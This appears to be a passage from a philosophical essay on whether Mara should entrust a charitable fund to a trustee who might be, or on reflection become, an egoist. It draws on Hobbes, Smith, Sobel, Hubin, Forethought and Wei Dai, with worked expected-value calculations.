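If Mara can't rely on the trustee's character, she could try to make honesty serve the trustee's interests. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes discusses a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever it benefits him. Hobbes focuses on cases where the other side has already done its part, as Mara will have once she hands over the money. He replies that someone known to break agreements can't expect anyone to accept him as an ally, except by mistake, and that it is foolish to rely on such mistakes for one's safety.

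This is good advice for someone who will need allies again, but less convincing for a trustee who can steal enough to retire. Suppose he manages 60 units, and that if Mara catches him stealing them he has to give them back and loses 40 units in future fees from other clients. If the chance of catching him is *d*, his expected gain from theft is

60(1 − *d*) − 40*d* = 60 − 100*d*.

So he does better by being honest only if *d* is above 60%. If Mara gives him 10 units at a time and inspects the accounts before each new payment, his expected gain from stealing one instalment is 10 − 50*d*, so honesty is better for him once *d* is above 20%. But if he is about to retire and has no future fees to lose, he gains by stealing unless he is certain to be caught or faces some further penalty, such as prison. A cleverer trustee is also harder to catch, so the worry about wisdom still applies, though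 to a lesser degree.

The encyclopedia entry *Ethical Egoism* is more optimistic. It argues that sensible egoists would agree to moral rules that benefit everyone who follows them, and would end up with a fairly familiar morality that forbids killing, lying and stealing. But such an agreement protects people because they can offer something in return or cause trouble if they are cheated. Mara can do both while she is healthy but neither if she develops dementia or dies, which is when she will most need her trustee. The patients she wants to help may never be able to do either. She therefore needs somebody else with the power and motive to enforce the contract, such as a court, a co-trustee or a charity entitled to the money.

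### Love, error and proxies without a good of their own

A trustee who loves Mara may want her to be happy for her own sake. His good and hers would then overlap, since he would be miserable if she were. Parfit's argument about dispositions also applies here, because most people's lives go better if they love somebody, even though love sometimes leads them to act against their interests. So a wise egoist could have a selfish reason to keep loving her.

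Still, love is a less reliable protection than it seems. It can end, and an egoist might try to end it if keeping it meant losing 100 units. It also protects Mara's welfare better than it protects her values. A devoted brother might think she is far too generous and spend the 70 units on a nicer retirement home for her. The studies of surrogates also showed that people can be bad at guessing what someone they love wants.

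Alternatively, Mara could choose a trustee who rejects egoism and wrongly believes that everyone ought to reduce suffering. He would spend the 70 units much as she wants. Her choice would be coherent, because a person can benefit from other people's false beliefs. Most people would happily accept help from someone who was mistaken about why he should give it.

But this gives Mara odd requirements for a trustee. He has to be clever enough to compare hospitals but not clever enough to discover the truth about what he ought to do. He might still discover it later, or an egoist might persuade him of it. His mistake also has to be one that benefits her. A consistent altruist might take the 30 units meant for her old age and give them to people who need them more, which would be bad for her by her own values and even worse by the standard of egoism. She would do better to entrust that money to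 someone who mistakenly believed that he owed special loyalty to his clients.

Finally, she could look for a proxy that has no good of its own. The principle that each person ought to pursue their own good would then give the proxy nothing to pursue. The statistical models that predict patients' preferences are presumably like this. A written rule that sends 5 units to the same hospice every January is too, though it is a stretch to call that a proxy.

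Whether an *independent* proxy could lack a good of its own depends on the theory of welfare. Such a proxy has preferences to follow by definition, so if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, it must have a good of its own. If welfare consists in pleasure, a proxy could have preferences but feel nothing. It would then have no selfish reason to take Mara's money, though it could still spend the money on something she would hate. A group such as a foundation may have no feelings either, but the people who run it do, and they could vote themselves large salaries.

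### How much should a small chance of egoism count?

A disproof of egoism would make all these precautions less urgent, but there may never be one. Sanford's *Discrediting Egoism* (2021) gives up on finding a knock-down argument against egoism and argues only that the theory is very implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also judges the objections to rational egoism indecisive. The grounds objection seems strong enough to make egoism unlikely, but it would be overconfident to rule egoism out. Let's say Mara thinks there is a 10% chance that egoism is correct.

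This affects her choice partly as a prediction about the trustee. Suppose he would come to accept egoism with 80% probability if it were true, and with 5% probability if it were false. These are guesses about psychology, and people might become selfish on reflection for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The overall chance that he accepts it is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

If the trustee accepts egoism, he keeps all 70 units. Otherwise he spends them more effectively than Mara could. She should let him decide if he would be at least 14% more effective, since 1/0.875 is about 1.14. A knowledgeable trustee could easily be that much better, and paying him in instalments would reduce the risk further. More than a third of the 12.5% chance that he accepts egoism comes from cases where egoism is false and he believes it anyway, so Mara should worry about this risk even if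 she is certain that egoism is wrong.

All of this uses Mara's present values as the standard. It is much harder to say how a 10% chance that egoism is correct should affect those values, because she would have to compare what matters according to egoism with what matters according to morality. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a popular method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives every option a score for how strong the reasons for choosing it are. One multiplies each score by the probability of the theory, adds the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

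In Makins's example, a lottery winner is deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner thinks an impartial moral theory is 40% likely to be true and a theory that favours family is 60% likely. Under the impartial theory, giving to the charity has a value of 1,000 and giving to relatives has a value of 10. Under the family theory, the values are 40 and 60. Giving to the charity therefore has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for giving to relatives. The charity has the higher expected value even though the winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true, because much more is at stake if the impartial theory is right.

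Mara could make a similar calculation about the 70 units. Suppose that each unit would do ten times as much good for patients as for her, and that she would get nothing from giving it away.

| Option | Score under impartial morality (90%) | Score under egoism (10%) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spend the 70 units on patients | 700 | 0 | 630 |
| Spend them on herself | 70 | 70 | 70 |

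On these numbers, she should give the money away unless she is more than 90% confident in egoism. But this assumes that a unit of benefit to Mara has the same score under both theories. An egoist might say that her own good matters far more than it does under impartial morality. If we multiply every egoist score by 100, spending the money on herself scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 7,000 = 763, and beats giving it away. Multiplying the scores doesn't change which actions are right under egoism, and neither theory specifies how to compare its scores with the other's.

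Some philosophers avoid the comparison. If people should act on the theory they find most likely, Mara can ignore egoism. If they should do whatever the true theory requires, however unlikely they think it is, her 10% confidence in egoism doesn't matter either, although she can't be sure what to do. It is also unclear whether egoism belongs in the calculation. Philosophers designed the method for people who want to act morally but don't know which moral theory is right, and most serious egoists now defend a view about rationality rather than morality.

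Makins would have the scores measure how much Mara would want each option if a given theory were true. These desires can reflect a compromise between her moral commitments and her own interests. The scores share a single scale because they all measure her desires. If she would want to help patients just as much after learning that egoism was correct, her 10% credence in egoism makes no difference to what she should do. An egoist would object that she would then want the wrong thing. But Makins's proposal is about how people can best pursue the ends they have, and it leaves open whether they ought to have different ones.

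## The objection that people may become egoists under reflection

Suppose Mara is certain that egoism is false. She may still doubt that her trustee would stay generous if he thought about his life for twenty years. He could reason his way into selfishness by mistake, or find, once he had all the facts, that he had never cared much about strangers. This objection to delegation needs no objective truth about what people ought to do, only a prediction about them. Nobody seems to have defended exactly this argument, but it could go like this:

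1. If people learned the relevant facts and thought for long enough, most of them would put their own good above everything else.
2. Someone who reflects unusually well is more likely than others to get that far.
3. An independent proxy acts on whatever preferences it ends up with.
4. So if Mara chooses an independent proxy because it reflects well, it will probably use her money for its own good.

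The prediction may also be true of Mara. If she would become selfish on reflection, a faithful trustee told to follow her reflective preferences would spend all 100 units on her and nothing on patients. This would horrify her today, even though he would be following her instructions. She can prevent it by telling him to follow her present values. If the trustee is independent, the risk is that he would become selfish on reflection, and she can't prevent that by changing the wording of her instructions.

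### Wanting the same thing for oneself

Delegators have reason to hope that people's values would converge after reflection, unless everyone would come to put their own good first. If people came to share other values, it should hardly matter who holds the money, but egoists would each use it for their own benefit.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, developed a useful way to describe such preferences. He treats a belief as a property that the believer takes himself to have. Ayars and Rosen (2021), in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, explain why with the case of Lingens, an amnesiac who wakes up in the Stanford library. Lingens might know every fact about the world, including that someone called Lingens is in the library, and still not know that he is Lingens.

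Lewis's account covers desires as well as beliefs. A runner who wants to win wants to have the property of winning. Every runner in the race wants that property, so in a sense they all want the same thing, although only one of them can get it. Ayars and Rosen compare them to Snow White and the Wicked Queen, who in a rather strained sense share a belief if each thinks she is the fairest in the land.

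Egoists are like the runners. Let *u*(*w*, *i*) be how well outcome *w* goes for person *i*. All egoists can accept the same function *u*, but Mara ranks outcomes by *u*(*w*, Mara) and an egoist trustee ranks them by *u*(*w*, trustee). The scores below are invented.

| What the fund pays for | Score for an egoist who is Mara | Score for an egoist who is the trustee | Score for anyone who wants less suffering |
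| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara's comfort | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| The trustee's comfort | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Pain relief for strangers | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Mara and the trustee could agree about every number in this table and still disagree about the money, because as egoists they would use different columns. If they both wanted less suffering, they would use the same column. So people can converge *in form*, meaning that they have parallel aims, without converging *in aim*, meaning that they share one. Only convergence in aim makes the trustee a good substitute for Mara.

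In 1996, James Dreier used preferences of this kind to explain what it means to accept egoism, and so to answer Brian Medlin's charge that egoists have inconsistent attitudes. On his account, an egoist who thinks that both Tom and Harry should win a race has just one preference, which is to be someone who does well for himself. The egoist also believes that each runner can do well for himself only by winning. The egoist can therefore approve of Tom's trying to win without wanting Tom to succeed.

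Ayars and Rosen think this account confuses clearly different views. They imagine Alan, an egomaniac who thinks everybody should serve him, waking up with no idea who he is. He still wants everybody to serve him, but he no longer wants them to serve Alan in particular, so Dreier was wrong to describe his egomania as a preference for Alan's happiness. This is a problem for a theory of what it means to accept a moral principle, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that people can want the same thing for themselves and therefore want different outcomes.

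Another objection does matter for choosing a proxy. Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2005) points out that many of our desires rank outcomes in which we don't exist. Mara might prefer a world where nobody is ever in severe pain, even if she were never born. Her preference can't be a desire to have some property in that world, because she isn't in it. A trustee with desires like this isn't a pure egoist. Mara could ask him what he would want for a world without him, although an egoist who wanted the job could lie.

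### Smith's hope

Michael Smith, who used the angry squash player to distinguish advice from example, hoped in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge in their desires. David Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) examines this hope. For Smith, fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes trying to make one's desires coherent and requires freedom from conditions such as depression.

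Smith means convergence on the same desires about oneself. In Sobel's simple example, all fully rational people would converge in this sense if each desired only their own pleasure. So even if Smith's hope came true completely, Mara's trustee could still want to spend her fund on a boat for the trustee's own pleasure.

Smith has to explain why some people would still prefer beer and others wine. He treats a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so that everyone can agree that people who like wine have reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel replies that this doesn't work for ideals, and borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. But he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Smith therefore needs fully rational people to agree about which preferences are ideals, and to have the same ideals.

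This distinction also matters if reflection would make Mara herself selfish. If her concern for strangers is like a taste, she should accept that a selfish Mara would have reason to keep the money. If it is an ideal, she wants the money to go to patients whatever she would come to want. If she then learned that reflection would make her selfish, she would have a reason to avoid it, or to sign the money away first. Most people who care about suffering probably treat this concern as an ideal. They wouldn't take a pill that made them indifferent to suffering, even if they would be content afterwards.

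Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral arguments tend to produce agreement, and that people have settled some moral disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel doubts that this shows much about rationality, because many of these arguments contained factual mistakes, relied on religious authority, or addressed people who were in no position to object. Others persuaded people who already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. To support his hope, Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different people came to agree because of facts and good reasoning.

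Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, is even more pessimistic. He sees no reason why someone who wants others to flourish and someone who wants them to suffer would ever converge, however carefully they both thought. He contrasts this with the kind of case optimists have in mind, in which two people want their friends to flourish but don't care about strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that could justify caring only about friends, find none that they are willing to defend, and come to want everyone to flourish.

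He also thinks that reflection could lead people with similar views to disagree more. Two people might begin with a small disagreement about income tax and end up as a radical egalitarian and a defender of laissez-faire. Even one person's reflection could have several equally good endpoints, because there may be more than one way to make their desires coherent.

Hubin's example of friends and strangers illustrates this last point better than he says. If you care about yourself and your friends but not about strangers, and can't find a relevant difference between your friends and strangers, you can remove the inconsistency by caring about everybody. If you also think there is an obvious relevant difference between yourself and everyone else, you can instead remove it by caring only about yourself. Coherence alone doesn't favour either solution. Most people would find the first more attractive,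 but because they already care about other people.

Smith's argument requires every possible rational being to converge, which makes it easy to attack. Mara only needs to know whether one particular trustee will want roughly what she wants. If they both care about pain because they are human, that agreement is just luck for Smith's purposes, as Hubin says of human convergence in general, but it is enough for Mara's.

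### Wandering apart

People's present agreement may be a poor guide to what they would value after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after each walks 10 metres, but small differences in direction will leave them far apart after 100 miles. On this picture, people agree today mainly because they have done so little reflection.

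In a simple model, how far apart the walkers end up depends heavily on whether anything pulls them together. Suppose each walker takes one-metre steps in random directions. After *n* steps each, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, which is 10 metres after 50 steps and 100 metres after 5,000. If both walkers also move a tenth of the way back towards the same tree before every step, the typical distance never rises much above 3 metres, however long they walk. If each instead moves a tenth of the way towards their own front door, they end up about as far apart as their houses.

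The tree is like a shared aim that good reasoning tends to favour, and the front doors are like parallel aims. There is some evidence that reflection draws people toward aims of one kind or the other, since people who change their minds after careful thought can often give arguments that would have persuaded their former selves. That wouldn't usually happen if their views were drifting aimlessly. But we can't easily tell from the early changes whether people are moving toward a shared aim or parallel ones, because egoists and altruists would both approve of health, wealth and rules against theft, which are useful for almost any purpose.

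Forethought makes a similar point about present moral agreement, and adds that some of this agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when intense pressure from the US government led it to stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A trustee who lives among generous people may be generous partly because his friends would think less of him otherwise. If so, he might not stay generous after a long period of thinking alone, or after moving to another town.

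Forethought considers convergence among humans alone less likely than either very little convergence or broad convergence that includes many aliens and AI systems. It argues that human nature is too vague to settle questions such as which experiences are best, so if people did converge on an answer, the cause would probably be something about the world or the arguments that would affect other minds too.

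But Forethought is asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve a nearly ideal future, and it assumes that even small disagreements about values could lose most of what is possible. Mara can tolerate much more disagreement. She and her trustee could have quite different theories of happiness and still both want to treat patients in severe pain. She has more to fear from a trustee who puts himself first than from one who disagrees with her about the best possible experience.

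### Reflecting and not acting on it

The objection also assumes that the trustee will reflect and then act on the conclusions. Forethought doubts that most people would. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, and you strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway. People may also restrict their reflection so that it can't threaten certain beliefs, as politicians do when they choose advisers who already agree with them. And people might prefer not to learn that they have a duty if believing in it would make them act on it.

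Forethought uses these points to argue that people might not become altruistic, but the same points also make it less likely that people will become egoists. A trustee who would be selfish after a million years of thought is no danger to Mara if he runs her fund for ten years and reflects little in that time. His reflective preferences matter only as far as they affect what he does during those ten years.

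This protection is weakest for the people Mara might otherwise most want to appoint. Someone who takes arguments seriously and rearranges his life around them could become an egoist and act on it within days. He could also become much more generous than she is. So Mara should expect the outcome to vary more with a reflective trustee than with an ordinary one.

However, an ordinary trustee may already be selfish enough that becoming an egoist would make little difference. Most people spend most of their income on themselves, their families and their friends, and greater wealth doesn't seem to change this much. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

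These figures describe people as they are, not what they would want on reflection. They also don't show that people are egoists, since a mother who spends everything on her children may care very little about herself. But if Mara made that mother an independent proxy, the money would still go to the mother's children and not to Mara's patients. Like egoism, "my children first" is an aim that people can share in form without wanting any of the same outcomes, so parallel aims are a danger even when people aren't egoists.

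### Where selfishness comes from

If selfish values depended on a mistake, reflection might remove them. Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, approaches this question by asking how someone could design a selfish agent, and describes three ways:

- The agent values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure.
- The agent has fixed values that contain a detailed description of itself, and it cares about whatever fits the description.
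- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so Dai thinks we are, or once were, more like the first or third design. But agents of those kinds have a reason to change themselves. Suppose you are about to become two copies, and one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, you care about both of your futures, so you want that copy to choose the 2 units, but if it values only its own pleasure, it will take the 1 unit. An egoist who foresaw this would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying.

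A selfish person who noticed this instability could freeze her present values, so that she kept caring about the same individual in future. She could also decide that letting her observations narrow her concern was a mistake, and rewind her values. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Dai doesn't know which response is right, and also considers keeping the unstable values, because we might prefer not to think in too alien a way.

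The copying example gives egoists less reason to become altruists than it might seem. It gives you a reason to care about both copies, since both are your future, but no reason to care about a stranger in a hospice. Rewinding would give you a reason to care about the stranger, but only if it is an error to learn which person you are and then favour that person. An egoist could reply that she has made no mistake and has simply found out whose pains she is going to feel. A commenter on Dai's post similarly argues that people are connected only to their own nervous systems, so it is concern for others that needs explaining.

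### Experiments on second thoughts

Psychologists have tested whether thinking makes people more selfish, but only over very short periods. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people put more money into a shared pot when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. This suggested that people's first impulse is to be generous and that they become more selfish when they think. But when many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017, they found almost no overall difference between hurried and delayed decisions. Researchers who have pooled the results of such experiments disagree about whether there is any general effect.

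Mara could learn little about long reflection from even a large effect. People given a few more seconds may use them to understand the rules of the game, or to guess what the other players will do, without reconsidering what they care about. They are also playing for small sums, whereas her trustee could take enough money to change his life.

University courses last longer, but their effects are hard to isolate. If economics students give less than other students, their courses may have made them selfish, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. An ethics course seems closer to the reflection philosophers have in mind, but the teacher chooses the readings, the students want good marks, and most of them go back to their normal lives after a few months. Any change in their behaviour may be due to one persuasive lecture. Even a study that followed people through decades of serious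 thought would have to separate the effects of thinking from those of age, money and having children.

There is no good experimental evidence about whether long reflection makes people selfish, so Mara's best evidence is about particular people. If a candidate has already spent years thinking about what he owes to others, and gives away more than he did when he started, that is better evidence for her than the average effect of a ten-second delay in an experiment.

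### How much is enough for one person?

Even if reflection made everyone selfish, delegation might still go fairly well if selfish wants were easy to satisfy. Suppose Mara would care only about her own comfort on reflection, and she gives her 100 units to a group of 1,000 people, including herself, which divides everything equally. She gets 0.1 units. If the value of *x* units to her is

*x*/(*x* + 0.01),

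her share is worth 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91 of the most she could ever get. If value is instead proportional to money, her share is worth only a thousandth of the whole fund.

In the formula, 0.01 units is the amount that gives her half of all the comfort she could want. The result depends heavily on this amount.

| Units that give Mara half of all the comfort she could want | Value of her 0.1 units, compared with keeping all 100 |
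| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9% |
| No limit to her wants (value proportional to money) | 0.1% |

Mara has been planning to spend 30 units on a comfortable old age, so the lower rows are much more realistic for her. The reply works better for someone deciding what to do with an enormous fortune, or for a future society so rich that a thousandth of its wealth would be plenty for anyone. If all 1,000 members had put in 100 units each, equal division would give everyone their money back.

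A group of egoists also might not divide the money equally. If the group decides by majority vote, 501 members could split the money among themselves and get about 0.2 units each. If Mara is as likely as anyone else to be in the majority, she has about a half chance of getting a share. She still gets 0.1 units on average, so she is no worse off if value is proportional to money. But if 0.01 units would buy half of all the comfort she could want, the expected value of her membership falls from 0.91 to about 0.48. People whose wants are easiest to satisfy therefore lose the most expected value when a group can exclude them.

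Easily satisfied wants can also make a single trustee more generous. Suppose he has the same formula for his own comfort and also values pain relief at 0.005 for each unit he gives away. Giving away all 100 units would then be worth 0.5 to him, half as much as maximum comfort. But his first unit or so makes him almost perfectly comfortable, so he does best by keeping about 1.4 units and giving away the other 98.6. If his comfort instead rose steadily with each unit, reaching the same maximum at 100, he would keep everything.

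Forethought accepts that people with huge resources would mostly spend them on whichever of their wants are slowest to be satisfied, but it doesn't accept that these wants would be altruistic. Someone might think that 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, want as many happy copies of himself as possible, or collect galaxies. He might also want a bigger art installation than his rival, in which case no fixed amount of resources would be enough. Similarly, Mara's trustee may be happy with his boat until his neighbour buys a longer one. If he doesn't care about patients at all, satisfying his wants early won't help them, because he has no reason to give them what is left.

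A weak concern for others can be more useful in a group. Suppose each of the 1,000 members has 0.1 units, the same easily satisfied wants, and the same slight concern for patients. Acting alone, none of them would give anything, because a little comfort matters far more to them than the small good that one donation does. But if they voted to make everyone give half, each would lose about 0.08 in comfort and gain 0.25 from the 50 units that went to patients, so they should all vote yes. People who look like egoists when they spend their own money could therefore still make a fairly good group proxy, if they share an aim and can make a binding agreement to pursue it.

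### When the risk is worth taking

Mara has to decide without knowing what reflection would do to anybody. Suppose she can achieve 50 by managing the fund herself, as measured by her own values. An independent proxy would achieve 90 if they share an aim and 0 if their aims are merely parallel. If *p* is the probability that they share an aim, delegating is worth 90*p* on average, so she should delegate if

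90*p* > 50, that is, if *p* > 5/9, or about 56%.

More generally, if she achieves *A* alone and the proxy achieves *H* with a shared aim and a smaller amount, *L*, with a parallel one, she should delegate when *p* is greater than (*A* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*).

| Situation | Mara alone | Proxy, shared aim | Proxy, parallel aim | Probability of a shared aim needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 50 | 90 | 0 | 56% |
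| Mara is good at choosing hospitals | 70 | 90 | 0 | 78% |
| Mara is bad at it | 20 | 90 | 0 | 22% |
| The proxy is only slightly better than she is | 50 | 60 | 0 | 83% |
| A mostly selfish proxy soon has enough and gives away the rest | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20% |
| A selfish proxy would use the money to do harm | 50 | 90 | −50 | 71% |

These numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter most. If selfish wants run out, the probability she needs can fall from 56% to 20%. Her own competence matters about as much, so it would be odd for her to worry a great deal about the trustee's possible egoism without asking how well she would spend the money herself.

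To estimate *p*, she has to consider how much the trustee will reflect. Suppose the chance that he shares her aim and keeps it is 85% if he never thinks deeply about his values, but only 40% if he does. If he were certain to think deeply, she should keep the money. But if the chance of that is 20%, *p* is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76, and she should delegate. So she could believe that reflection makes most people selfish and still sensibly appoint an ordinary trustee.

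Evidence that people would converge isn't always a reason to delegate. Suppose Mara thinks that people with time to reflect have a 35% chance of converging on a shared aim, a 25% chance of converging on putting themselves first, and a 40% chance of scattering. A proxy who reflects that much would achieve 90 for her in the first case, 0 in the second, and 20 in the third. Delegating is then worth 0.35 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 39.5, which is worse than managing alone. If she rules out scattering but learns nothing about what people would converge on, the chance of a shared aim rises to 58%, and delegating is worth 52.5. If she rules out scattering because she learns that people would become selfish, delegating is worth less than before.

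The answer can also change if Mara judges the result by her own reflective preferences. She and the trustee then share an aim only if both stay altruistic on reflection. Suppose each has a 70% chance of doing so. If their conclusions are independent, the chance that both stay altruistic is only 49%, and she should keep the money. If they think so similarly that they would always reach the same kind of conclusion, the chance is 70%, and she should delegate. That trustee is a better choice than one who has a 90% chance of staying altruistic but whose conclusions are independent of hers, because she and the second trustee have only a 63% chance of both staying altruistic. By her present values, though, the second trustee is clearly better.
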